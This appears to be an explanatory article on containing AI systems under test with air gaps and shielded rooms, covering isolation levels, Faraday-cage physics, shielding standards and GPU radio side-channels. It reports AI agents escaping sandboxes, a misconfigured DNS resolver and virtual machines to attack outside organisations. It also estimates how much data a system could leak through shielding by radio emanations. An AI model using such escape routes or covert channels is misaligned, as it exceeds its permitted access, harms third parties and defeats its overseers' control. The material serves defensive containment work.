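# Testing an AI System in an Air-Gapped, Electromagnetically Shielded Room

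## What it means to test an AI system in isolation

Testing an AI system in isolation means running it on computers from which it cannot reach any machine, network or person outside the test. Software settings can provide some of this isolation. The strictest arrangement removes every network connection and puts the computers in a room whose metal walls weaken radio signals. Interest in such arrangements grew in 2026, after AI systems under test at several companies got out of environments that their operators had meant to be closed and broke into other organisations' computers.

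A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with the files that store them and enough hardware can run it. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to act over many steps. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Containment means all the measures that keep a system under test from affecting anything outside the test. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) use the word in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* for the barriers that would let researchers test a system reliably even if it tried to falsify the test or break out.

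### One test, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new agent can find and exploit a security flaw in a program. Staff first copy the model's weights into the memory of the processors that will run it. The weights are usually stored elsewhere on the company's network, and a login service checks that the person requesting them is allowed to have them, so the test uses the network twice before the model produces any output. An outside evaluator without a copy of the weights depends on the network even more, because all questions and answers must pass between the evaluator and the developer's servers.

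Next, the evaluation software prepares a workspace where the agent can run commands. *Sandboxing*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains how this works in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The main test process receives the model's requests to use tools, and risky work, such as shell commands or Python code, runs in a separate isolated environment. That environment contains the agent's commands but not the model, which runs elsewhere. The workspace also needs software, which normally comes over the internet. OpenAI used to give its test environments access to Artifactory, a third-party product that supplies software packages, so that models could install what they needed even for tasks with internet access switched off.

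The agent then works, sometimes for hours. The model proposes a command, the workspace runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which proposes the next command. Some tasks need the live web at this stage. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real targets.

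During a test, the machines send out logs and performance figures, and programs log in to one another. These connections can give an AI system a way to reach the internet, even though they look harmless. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. OpenAI then cut back the links between its test systems and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company had its own agents attack this arrangement, they found "vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", enough for limited forms of internet access.

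Finally, people usually read the results remotely. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world. Apart from the web access, these connections have little to do with what the test measures and are there because they make modern computing easier.

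### Six levels of isolation

Engineers can close these paths to different degrees. The table runs from the weakest boundary to the strongest.

| Level | What enforces the boundary | A single error that would open it |
|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | A rule in software: the operating system limits which files, programs and connections a process may use | A bug in the operating system or in the sandbox's own code |
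| Virtual machine | A rule in software, with help from the processor: the agent works in a simulated computer inside the real one | A bug that lets code in the simulated computer run on the real one |
| Filtered network | A device or program, such as a firewall, that passes traffic only to approved destinations | A wrong entry on the approved list, or a flaw in an approved service |
| Offline cluster | Network settings and perimeter equipment that cut a whole group of computers off from the internet | One wrong setting, or one forgotten service with a link to both sides |
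| Air gap | The absence of a path, wired or wireless | A person who plugs in a cable, a phone or an infected drive |
| Air gap inside a shielded room | The absence of a path, plus conducting walls that weaken radio signals | A network cable run through the wall, which defeats the gap and the shield together |

The levels can nest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a combination of sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. AISI instead sorts isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model gets, and whether it may execute code), host (whether it can break out into the machine underneath) and network. The sandbox and the virtual machine belong to the host axis, and the rest of the table belongs mostly to the network axis.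 The table has no row for tooling, though limiting tools may be the easiest control to apply, since a model that can only answer questions in text has no command line to misuse.

Software boundaries have a poor record. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for their 2017 guidelines and found that every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. In 2026, agents that OpenAI used to test its own defences found ways out of its virtual machines, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

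A filtered network puts a device between the agent and the internet, and its weak point is whatever the device lets through. Sometimes an agent can get out without finding a bug. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for the large developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" and that Irregular insisted this was not a sandbox escape. The outside organisations were compromised either way, though the distinction may matter for Irregular's reputation.

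An offline cluster is supposed to block all outside traffic, but it relies on settings to do so, and its machines are still physically connected to equipment that leads to other networks. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the live internet from an environment that was supposed to have none, Lowyat.NET reports. The model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver, part of the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. Business Standard adds that the agent reached an outside chatbot.

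At every level up to the offline cluster, the flaw that opens the boundary may already exist when the test begins, and an agent with a command line can look for it unaided. An air gap removes the existing path, so someone has to introduce a new one, which does happen. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) warns that developers may create unintended connections to work around technical problems. It also describes a leak that requires no help from anyone inside. Computers give off radio signals as they work, and an AI system could in principle communicate with an outside listener by adjusting details of its computation. These unintended signals are called emanations, and they are the reason for adding a shield.

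### What counts as an air gap

The standard official definition of an air gap comes from CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reproduces the 2015 wording, which describes it as an interface between two systems at which "they are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated", so that data crosses only by hand, under human control. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, also draws on CNSSI 4009, but warns readers not to take its entries as "official" or "preferred" for any particular field.

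The wording describes two systems, so calling a system "air-gapped" is incomplete without saying what it is separated from. The wording also doesn't mention radio, and both points cause problems in practice.

A machine with its network cable unplugged but its Wi-Fi card still installed should clearly not count as air-gapped for AI testing, because the agent at the command line might be able to switch the card on. Yet it passes a literal reading of the definition, since it has no physical connection to another system and, while the card is off, no logical one. In 2022 a working group of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates agree on common rules, discussed the definition's failure to mention wireless connections, and one proposal added the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, worried that people might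 still think they could prevent a wireless connection at a "more logical level", in other words by changing a setting. He expected that nobody could overcome an air gap without physical manipulation that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable where no cable should be. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* is similarly strict and requires a computer that is incapable of connecting, by wire or wirelessly, so the machine with the dormant card fails both standards.

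A data diode, which is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, is harder to classify. Under the CNSS wording, two networks joined by a diode are not air-gapped, because they are physically connected and data crosses the link automatically. Vendors use the term more loosely. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* counts diodes as "electronic air gaps" and also lists "operational air gaps" that keep some connectivity behind firewalls, which leaves the term with little meaning. It is more reasonable to call a diode an air gap than a firewall, because the diode's one-way behaviour comes from the hardware and no command from an agent can reverse it. Its effect on a test depends on which way it points. An inward diode can deliver software packages and lets nothing out. An outward diode can carry logs to the staff, along with anything the agent is able to write into them, but no reply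 can come back through it, so the agent cannot use it to browse the web or operate a remote machine.

In May 2024 Microsoft announced a service for US intelligence agencies, based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, in what it called an "air-gapped" environment. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reports that the service was cut off from the internet, ran on a special network that only the US government could reach, and was in theory open to about 10,000 people. Whether that is an air gap depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. There may well be a gap between the government's network and the internet, but there is none between the model and its users' network, and an agent in the same position could have thousands of people's terminals to try to exploit. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls "airgap" an "underspecified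 term" that plays down the compromises involved in isolating services that are connected by nature.

For AI testing, the definition of an air gap has to be stricter than the official one about radio and can be slightly more lenient about data diodes. An air gap here means that a computer system has no wired or wireless connection to other networks, so data crosses only when a person carries it or through an approved one-way device. The "system" includes only the machines that run the test, not an office network full of users.

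### Keeping secrets in and keeping actions in

Governments usually build air gaps to protect information. CNSS's *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* applies to departments and contractors that handle classified or controlled information. Microsoft's service was also meant to protect information. Its model could read files but not learn from them, so that secret material would not surface in a later answer. FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure* recommends hardware with few external interfaces, little or no wireless capability and a design that physically prevents sensitive data from leaving. A developer's weights are also secrets, because they are files that somebody could steal, as The Decoder points out in its coverage of OpenAI's security proposals.

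The same equipment can be used to keep information secret or to contain an AI system's actions. Designers who want secrecy mostly worry about outsiders and disloyal staff, and they treat the software inside as a tool. For containment, they have to treat that software as a possible adversary that could act on its surroundings, including the people nearby. An internal network whose users all hold security clearances may therefore be acceptable for secrecy but unsuitable for containment, because it gives the AI system a route out of the test.

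Both aims involve limiting exposure, meaning contact between the tested system and the outside, whether the system reaches out or outsiders reach, steal or leak it. An air gap reduces exposure in both directions but does much less for the test itself. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues want a container that also protects log files from tampering, lets staff restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, and stops simultaneous experiments from communicating with one another. A disconnected computer can fail to do any of these things, and their 2017 guidelines give this as the reason an air gap is insufficient. A facility officially approved for secret documents is therefore not automatically a good place to test an agent, although much of its construction would be useful for that purpose.

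### Whether anyone has done it

There is no known published account of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, being tested in a shielded room. Even air gaps alone seem to be uncommon in AI testing. In July 2026, security experts told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that air-gapped test environments may be essential in future, which suggests they were not yet standard practice. In October, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on organisations to physically disconnect models with cyber capabilities from the internet, according to UA.News' *More than 200 experts urge isolating cyber-capable AI models from the internet*.

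The nearest well-documented practice is OpenAI's use of an offline cluster. Engadget reports that since October 2026 the company has trained its most capable models on saved web pages, without live internet access, and that it also considers live access unnecessary for "most evaluation."

Government testing may come closer, but the evidence is limited. Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation will evaluate those companies' models in classified environments. The article carries a language model's byline, so it deserves some caution. Some classified facilities are shielded, but there is no public evidence that these evaluations take place in one, though a test there might well leave no public record.

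Language models run behind air gaps in ordinary use. Gheorghe-Roman's conference talk *AI in the Dark* (2026) describes taking an AI service from demonstration to production in a defence environment with no internet, cloud interfaces or external services. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that technologies for preventing compromising radio emissions were available, though mainly in military use. On the public record, a shielded room for testing frontier models is a design that someone could build from these known parts.

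## How a shielded room blocks radio signals

The metal wall is the oldest part of the design. According to *Mathematics of the Faraday Cage* (Chapman, Hewett and Trefethen, 2015), Benjamin Franklin had noted by 1755 that a continuous metal shell has no electric field inside it, and Michael Faraday reported experiments with a twelve-foot cube of wire mesh in 1836. People still call such enclosures Faraday cages. A shielded room is a large Faraday cage with a door, and most of the engineering goes into the door and the other openings.

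### What the metal does

The simplest case is a field that does not change, such as the one around a charged object. Some of the electrons in a metal are free to move. An outside field pushes them towards one side of the shell, which makes that side negative and leaves the opposite side positive. The separated charges produce a field that points the other way, and the electrons keep moving until the two fields cancel within the metal. The whole shell is then at one voltage, so the empty space it encloses has no voltage differences and therefore no field.

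A radio wave is a changing electric field and a changing magnetic field that travel together. At 2.4 GHz, a frequency that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth both use, the electric field reverses almost five billion times a second. It drives the free electrons in the room's metal walls back and forth, and this changing current gives off a new wave, as it does in a transmitting antenna. On the side the signal came from, the new wave travels back towards the source as a reflection. In the forward direction, it nearly cancels the original. The small part of the signal that enters the metal also drives currents, and the metal's resistance turns their energy into heat. Each layer of the same thickness absorbs the same fraction of the wave that reaches it, so the wave weakens exponentially with depth.

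A shielded room blocks outgoing radio signals as well as it blocks incoming ones, because the signal loss between an antenna inside and an antenna outside is the same whichever one is transmitting.

Engineers measure the result as shielding effectiveness, which is how much weaker a signal becomes on crossing the shield. The unit is the decibel (dB), and every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so 30 dB is a factor of a thousand. For a solid sheet:

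shielding effectiveness = absorption + reflection

A third term corrects for waves that bounce back and forth inside the metal. It is negligible once absorption exceeds about 10 dB.

Absorption depends on the skin depth, the distance over which the field in the metal falls to about 37% of its strength:

skin depth = √(2 / (ω × μ × σ))

Here ω is the angular frequency (2π times the frequency), μ is the metal's magnetic permeability and σ is its electrical conductivity. A signal loses 8.69 dB for each skin depth of metal it passes through. Higher-frequency signals have smaller skin depths, so a given sheet absorbs more of them.

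Copper foil 0.1 mm thick, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, absorbs far more at high frequencies than at low ones. At 2.4 GHz, the skin depth in copper is about 1.35 micrometres, so the foil is about 74 skin depths thick and absorbs over 600 dB. Reflection adds about 74 dB, and no receiver could detect the remaining signal. At 50 Hz, the frequency of mains electricity in much of the world, the skin depth is 9.3 mm and the same foil absorbs only about 0.1 dB.

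Reflection blocks little of a 50 Hz field from a nearby coil or transformer. A wave reflects strongly when its ratio of electric to magnetic field is very different from the ratio inside the metal. That ratio is tiny in metal and large in an ordinary radio wave. The slowly changing field around a coil is almost entirely magnetic, so the mismatch is much smaller. A constant magnetic field drives no current in copper and passes through it, which is why a compass works in a copper room. Steel blocks slowly changing magnetic fields better than copper because its higher permeability shortens the skin depth and draws the field into the wall.

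Commercial rooms also block low-frequency magnetic fields less well. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) lists shielding of 20 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kHz, 56 dB at 14 kHz and 100 dB at 100 kHz, and 110 dB against radio waves from 30 MHz to 1 GHz. These are the manufacturer's figures, but they follow the pattern the formula predicts. Low-frequency magnetic fields carry data poorly over any distance, because the field of a small coil falls with the cube of the distance, but they still matter for emanations picked up close to the wall.

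### Why openings decide the result

A sheet of foil can provide over 600 dB of shielding at radio frequencies, so the weak points of a shielded room are the gaps in the metal rather than the metal itself.

The currents that block the wave have to flow freely across the wall. A slot forces them to go around its ends, which creates a voltage across the slot and makes it radiate on the far side much like an antenna. The slot's length matters far more than its width, so a hairline crack can leak badly if it is long enough. A strip of paint along a seam can have the same effect because it keeps the two pieces of metal from touching.

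A common rule of thumb for a slot of length L is:

shielding effectiveness ≈ 20 × log10(wavelength / 2L)

At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm. If a door fails to make contact along 1.5 cm of its edge, the formula gives about 12 dB of shielding for the room, even if the walls could provide hundreds of decibels. A slot half a wavelength long, or 6.25 cm, leaves the room with no shielding. The same gap lets more through at higher frequencies, and at 10 GHz the 1.5 cm gap is half a wavelength long, so the room has no shielding at that frequency.

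The rule assumes a hole in a thin sheet, and real joints do somewhat better because the metal overlaps. Still, builders can't rely on making gaps small, because by this formula a single slot would have to be shorter than 0.07 mm to leave 60 dB of shielding at 2.4 GHz. Instead, they press clean metal against clean metal along the whole length of every joint.

### Why mesh is a poor substitute for sheet

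A wire mesh, which is mostly openings, shields less well than textbooks had suggested. Chapman, Hewett and Trefethen were surprised to find no standard mathematical analysis of the Faraday cage. In the best-known treatment, from his physics lectures, Richard Feynman predicted that the field falls off exponentially behind the wires. Chapman and colleagues think his analysis is wrong because he assumed every wire had the same charge and no thickness. In a real cage, the wires are connected, so they have the same voltage but different charges.

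Their main model is a ring of parallel wires, seen end-on, with a charged object outside. They calculated the field at the centre for different numbers and thicknesses of wire. When the radius of each wire was 1% of the radius of the ring, the field at the centre was about 32% of its unshielded value with 10 wires (a reduction of roughly 10 decibels), 14% with 20 (17 decibels) and 5% with 40 (27 decibels). With wires a tenth as thick, 40 wires reduced the field only to 14% of its unshielded value.

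When the wires are thin and numerous, the remaining field is roughly proportional to |log r| / n, where r is the radius of the wires and n is their number. Doubling the number of wires therefore only halves the field, a reduction of about 6 dB. The shielding is this weak because it takes work to push charge onto a thin wire, so the charge that moves to oppose the outside field stops before cancelling it completely. Chapman and colleagues show that a cage could be exponentially effective if its wires carried the same charges as a solid shell would at those points. An outside field doesn't produce those charges on real wires, but if it did, 40 of them would leave a field of around a trillionth of a unit at the centre.

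This model is two-dimensional and assumes a static field, so its numbers don't apply directly to Wi-Fi. For a three-dimensional cage in a static field, Chapman and colleagues expect much the same behaviour, and crossing the wires in both directions improves the shielding by slightly less than a factor of two. They expect shielding against waves to be generally weaker. If the wavelength is close to one at which the enclosed space resonates, a strong field can build up inside even though the holes are much smaller than the wavelength. *Homogenized boundary conditions and resonance effects in Faraday cages* (2016) confirms that a cage can amplify an incoming wave in this way, and that the effect is strongest with thick wires. According to *Electromagnetic shielding by thin periodic structures and the Faraday cage effect* (2018), a mesh can block waves of every polarisation (orientation of the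 electric field), but parallel wires can't.

Solid metal sheet is the obvious choice for a room that needs 100 dB of shielding. In the ring model, shielding becomes perfect once the wires are thick enough to touch each other.

### Doors, wires, fibre and air

A sealed metal box would be an excellent shield, but a test room needs openings for people, for the computers' electricity and air, and possibly for data leaving the room. Each opening needs its own protection. The US Defense Department's guide specification for bolted shielded rooms, NAVFAC's *TEMPEST Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), describes the openings and their protection in detail. NAVFAC is the US Navy's construction command, and TEMPEST is the government's name for protection against emanations.

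An ordinary door has a gap several metres long around its edge. A shielded door closes this gap with finger stock, a row of springy metal strips, usually of a copper-beryllium alloy, that press against the frame. The strips carry current across the gap and divide it into many short slots. NAVFAC requires at least one row, concealed within the door and frame to prevent accidental damage. The door shields the room only while closed, and it must then shield at least as well as the rest of the room. To check for wear, the manufacturer opens and closes a test door 5,000 times, and the clearance between door and frame must not change by more than 2 mm. Conductive gaskets are an alternative, but they wear out sooner in frequently used doors.

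**Power lines.** A wire that runs through the wall acts as an antenna on both sides. It picks up radio signals inside, carries them out as current and radiates them outside. A power filter prevents this by passing the low-frequency mains current and blocking higher frequencies. Its coils resist rapidly changing current, and its capacitors divert that current into the shield. NAVFAC's default is a loss of at least 100 dB from 14 kHz to 10 GHz. NSA's *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), commonly called NSA 94-106, sets the same loss for the power system but starts at 1 kHz. Signals below 1 kHz can leave with the mains current.

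Each conductor needs its own filter. The filters sit in a metal box with separate compartments for the incoming and outgoing wires, because otherwise a signal could jump from one wire to the other and bypass the filter.

**Optical fibre.** Fibre carries light through glass and conducts no electricity, so it does not act as an antenna. It enters through a narrow metal tube, which is open at both ends and still blocks radio. A wave cannot travel down a tube that is much narrower than its wavelength. The lowest frequency that can travel through a round tube is called its cutoff:

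cutoff frequency ≈ 0.586 × speed of light / diameter

Well below the cutoff, the field loses about 32 dB over each length of tube equal to its diameter. This works only if the tube contains no metal. A wire down the middle would turn it into a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff. NAVFAC therefore bans all conductors from these tubes, including the metal strands that strengthen some fibre cables.

A fibre can break the air gap even if it doesn't weaken the shield, because it can carry far more data than any leak in the wall. In an air-gapped room, the only acceptable fibre is one that serves an approved one-way device.

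**Air vents.** A honeycomb vent is a panel of many small metal tubes that let air through to cool the computers. A tube 5 mm wide weakens radio waves below a cutoff frequency of about 35 GHz. If it is 20 mm long, or four times its width, it provides about 128 dB of protection well below the cutoff. The protection declines closer to the cutoff, to about 110 dB at 18 GHz. Waves above the cutoff can pass through the vent, including the 60 GHz signals that some short-range Wi-Fi equipment uses. Blocking those signals requires narrower tubes, which have a higher cutoff.

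NAVFAC's general rule requires tubes to be at least five diameters long, which gives about 160 dB of attenuation. But if the cell sizes and panel thicknesses it suggests for honeycomb vents are paired in the order listed, the tubes are only four diameters long. The difference hardly matters at Wi-Fi frequencies, but a builder following the guide would have to decide which figure to use.

### How much signal gets out

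Whether 12 dB or 100 dB is enough depends on how strong the original signal is and how weak a signal a receiver can use. Suppose a computer in the room has a 100-milliwatt Wi-Fi transmitter and someone is listening 10 m away.

Engineers express such powers in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, so 100 milliwatts is 20 dBm. With simple antennas and nothing in the way, a 2.4 GHz signal loses about 60 dB over 10 m because it spreads out. A 100-milliwatt signal therefore arrives at about -40 dBm, or a ten-thousandth of a milliwatt, which is strong for Wi-Fi. Shielding lowers this figure by its attenuation in decibels.

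The receiver also picks up noise, some of which is unavoidable because the random motion of electrons at room temperature produces it. In a Wi-Fi channel 20 MHz wide, this noise is about -101 dBm. Ordinary equipment can't do much with a signal weaker than the noise, but a specially built receiver can, by spreading each bit of the message over a long time and averaging. Claude Shannon worked out the limit on how much data any receiver can extract:

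maximum data rate = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal power / noise power)

The table applies this formula to four cases. The 60 dB row is NAVFAC's default requirement for a bolted room.

| Barrier | Signal 10 m away | Compared with the noise | Theoretical maximum data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -40 dBm | 61 dB above | about 405 Mbit/s |
| Room with a 1.5 cm door gap | -52 dBm | 49 dB above | about 325 Mbit/s |
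| 60 dB room | -100 dBm | 1 dB above | about 23 Mbit/s |
| 100 dB room | -140 dBm | 39 dB below | about 3.6 kbit/s |

The room with the door gap removes about 94% of the signal's power but reduces the theoretical data rate by only a fifth, so an ordinary laptop outside could probably connect without difficulty. This is why people tend to overestimate moderate shielding. Chapman and colleagues mention that a mobile phone shut inside a microwave oven will still ring when called.

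The 60 dB room would probably stop ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, which needs a signal well above the noise. It might not stop someone with a purpose-built receiver, because the theoretical limit on the data rate is still high enough for video.

At 100 dB, the limit falls to about 3.6 kbit/s, which is about 450 characters of text a second, or 13 megabytes over an eight-hour test. A model's weights would be hard to steal at this rate, since one terabyte would take about 70 years to send, but a password or a short set of instructions would take less than a second. Real equipment would fall well short of Shannon's limit. A listener 100 m away would receive a hundredth of the signal, though a good directional antenna could make up much of that loss.

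The data rate limit is higher for signals going in, because an outsider can use a more powerful transmitter than those built into the devices in the room. If the outsider transmitted 100 watts from 10 m away, the limit for a Wi-Fi receiver inside the 100 dB room would be over 3 Mbit/s.

More shielding would lower these rates, but no amount would bring them to zero. The staff therefore also have to remove the transmitters and receivers: the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth parts of every computer, wireless keyboards, and the phones in people's pockets. After that, only the computers' emanations remain. These are much weaker than a Wi-Fi signal, so 100 dB of shielding leaves much less for a receiver to pick up. The shield is then a second line of defence, which also helps if somebody forgets to remove a phone.

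### How builders test a room

To measure shielding effectiveness, testers place a transmitting and a receiving antenna a fixed distance apart with nothing between them and record the signal. They repeat the measurement at the same distance with the wall between the antennas. The difference in decibels is the shielding effectiveness at that place and frequency. The receiver must be sensitive enough to detect the signal that passes through the wall, because otherwise the test measures the limits of the equipment.

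The usual method for measuring a room's shielding is IEEE 299, which the engineers' association IEEE (2007) published for enclosures at least 2 m in every dimension. *The State of IEEE EMC Standards in 2025*, an article in the trade magazine In Compliance, calls it probably the most widely used IEEE standard on electromagnetic compatibility. The standard covers 9 kHz to 18 GHz, a range that can be extended, and uses a different procedure for each of three frequency bands. The middle band, from 20 to 300 MHz, needs its own procedure because rooms of ordinary size resonate there. For example, a cube-shaped room 3 m across first resonates at about 71 MHz.

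IEEE 299 contains no pass mark. The room's owner chooses the test frequencies and the required decibels of shielding, so a seller who says only that a room was "tested to IEEE 299" has not said how well it shields.

The standard is also out of date. IEEE has listed the 2006 edition as inactive since 30 March 2023, an administrative status for standards that go ten years without a revision. In February 2025, IEEE approved a project to replace it with a new standard of the same title, *Standard Method for Measuring the Effectiveness of Electromagnetic Shielding Enclosures*, which would raise the normal upper frequency limit from 18 to 40 GHz. Draft minutes from July 2026 show that the IEEE EMC Society (2026) expected a complete draft by the end of the year and that members had raised the question of extending that limit to 300 GHz.

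NSA 94-106 sets minimum shielding levels, which In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* puts as high as 100 dB at 10 GHz. Testers measure magnetic fields from 1 kHz to 1 MHz, electric fields from 1 kHz to 10 MHz, and radio waves at 100 MHz, 400 MHz, 1 GHz and 10 GHz. They check the walls, floor, ceiling, whole door frame, air ducts, filters and every accessible joint. Where possible, they put the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, which tests the direction that matters most for containment. NSA counts the lowest shielding reading as the result for the whole room. This is sensible because an average would hide a single bad seam that a signal could pass through.

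The public text of NSA 94-106 dates from October 1994. NAVFAC still calls for it in its May 2026 guide, although the guide's reference list dates the specification to 1964, apparently because NAVFAC confused it with the document it replaced. The specification's age matters mainly at the highest frequencies, because a room that passes the test at 10 GHz can still leak at 60 GHz.

NAVFAC adds a test during construction. Workers attach leads to opposite corners of the shield, feed a signal into the metal and run a handheld detector along every seam. They mark any place where the reading jumps by more than 10 dB, repair it and test again. The final measurement comes after the electricians and plumbers finish, because each hole they make in the shield could create a new leak.

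A specification for an AI test room would have to be stricter than NAVFAC's default of 60 dB up to 18 GHz. ETS-Lindgren's figures of 100 dB or more up to 40 GHz suggest that manufacturers can supply better rooms as standard products, but these figures are for a new room. NSA requires a shielded room to keep its rated performance for at least five years, provided the owner follows the manufacturer's maintenance instructions. A door that people use every day will need the most maintenance.

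## What the shield adds to an air gap

An air-gapped test computer has no network cable and should have no radio, but a developer might still want a shield for four reasons. The shield could block signals from a radio that staff overlooked or brought in, and it could stop outsiders from eavesdropping on the equipment. It might also block radio signals that an AI system produced in a way nobody had planned for, or protect the test from outside interference. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others.

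### Radios that staff forget or bring in

An air gap depends on somebody finding and removing every radio. This is harder than unplugging cables, because a wireless chip can be a few millimetres wide and built into a circuit board without the buyer asking for it. Many desktop motherboards come with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Most servers don't, though some manufacturers offer a wireless module that lets a technician manage the machine from a phone.

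Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. It keeps working while the main machine is switched off and is easy to forget. It normally communicates through a network cable, and the shield does not stop signals carried by a cable, so someone has to unplug the cable.

A shielded room cuts a mobile phone off from its network once the door closes, but a shield alone does not stop sound from leaving through a telephone wire. NSA's *TEMPEST* warns that a telephone could pick up the sounds of a cipher machine in the same room if someone had bugged it or left it off the hook. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes this declassified internal history to Jeffrey Friedman and dates it to 1972.

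There is no known published case of an AI system escaping a test through a forgotten radio. The argument for guarding against this is that people overlook things, such as OpenAI's misconfigured DNS resolver. The shield works even if nobody knows the radio is there.

### Eavesdropping on the equipment

Eavesdroppers can exploit the signals a computer unintentionally emits, and TEMPEST protection is meant to prevent this. According to the NSA, these signals can travel half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along nearby conductors such as power lines and water pipes.

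In 1943, engineers at Bell Telephone's laboratory were testing a machine that encrypted teletypewriter messages when one of them happened to notice that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked each time the machine advanced. He found he could read the original message from the spikes. The US Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this outside a laboratory, so the engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from one of its code rooms in New York. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

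Bell proposed three remedies that are still in use: shielding against signals in the air, filtering for signals on wires, and masking, which hides a signal among others. The Signal Corps rejected Bell's modified machine because it was so enclosed that it overheated and was hard to maintain. Commanders were told to control the ground around their code rooms instead. People then largely forgot the problem until 1951, when the CIA reported reading text from the same type of machine a quarter of a mile down its signal line. In response, NSA's predecessor required stations to control 200 feet in all directions, a figure the history calls "quite arbitrary".

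Foreign governments seem to have been interested too. In 1962, a US officer in Japan found a concealed antenna about a hundred feet from his code room, but it disappeared before anyone could examine it. The history doesn't establish who put it there or whether it picked up anything useful.

*Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, a paper from the University of Cambridge, reports that amateurs can now afford the hardware needed to reconstruct text from a modern screen's emissions, and that some flat-panel displays are at least as vulnerable as older tube displays. In an AI test, the screen on which staff read the agent's output may therefore be an easier target than the processors that run the model.

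### What a GPU's emissions reveal about a model

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system called ModelSpy can work out a model's architecture from the radio emissions of the GPU running it. The architecture is the model's structure, including the number and type of its layers, or stages of calculation, and settings such as each layer's size.

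The method works rather like receiving AM radio. Parts of the GPU, such as its memory clock, constantly emit a radio signal. Each layer of a model reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which makes the signal stronger or weaker. A receiver records the changes, and a neural network that the researchers trained on other models converts the recording into a list of layers. A recording takes 0.12 seconds on average.

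Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on 260 architectures that it had not seen in training, using five consumer GPUs. It identified the correct layer type at 97.6% of the moments in the recordings and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. The 97.6% is an average across the five GPUs, with the receiver normally 1 m away, and isn't the result for listening through a wall. The researchers tested walls with one GPU and 100 architectures:

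| Between the GPU and the receiver | Layer types correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |

An ordinary wall therefore gives almost no protection. Distance gives more protection. Accuracy on layer types was still above 86% at 5 m but fell to about 42% at 7 m. In a preliminary experiment, a dish antenna extended the range to more than 10 m.

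The headline accuracy also overstates how complete the reconstructions were, because it counts moments in time and so gives more weight to layers that run for longer. Correcting ModelSpy's list of layers took an average of about 14 changes for every 100 layers in the real model. The reconstructions were still useful to an attacker. Images designed to fool a copy with the reconstructed architecture also fooled the original model about 20 percentage points more often than images designed using a mixture of standard architectures.

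ModelSpy did not recover any weights, and Xiao and colleagues say they were not trying to. Someone who knows only the architecture would still have to train the model. The experiments were also far from a test on a frontier system. The researchers recorded signals from a GPU running Llama, Meta's family of language models, and suggest that the method could extend to such models. They left that for later work, along with models that run across several GPUs, as frontier models do.

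In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe directly over a small GPU's chip and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They also looked for leakage from a language model with about a billion weights, at distances of up to 1 m. After 300,000 recordings, a statistical test could detect whether a single chosen weight was changing or staying the same.

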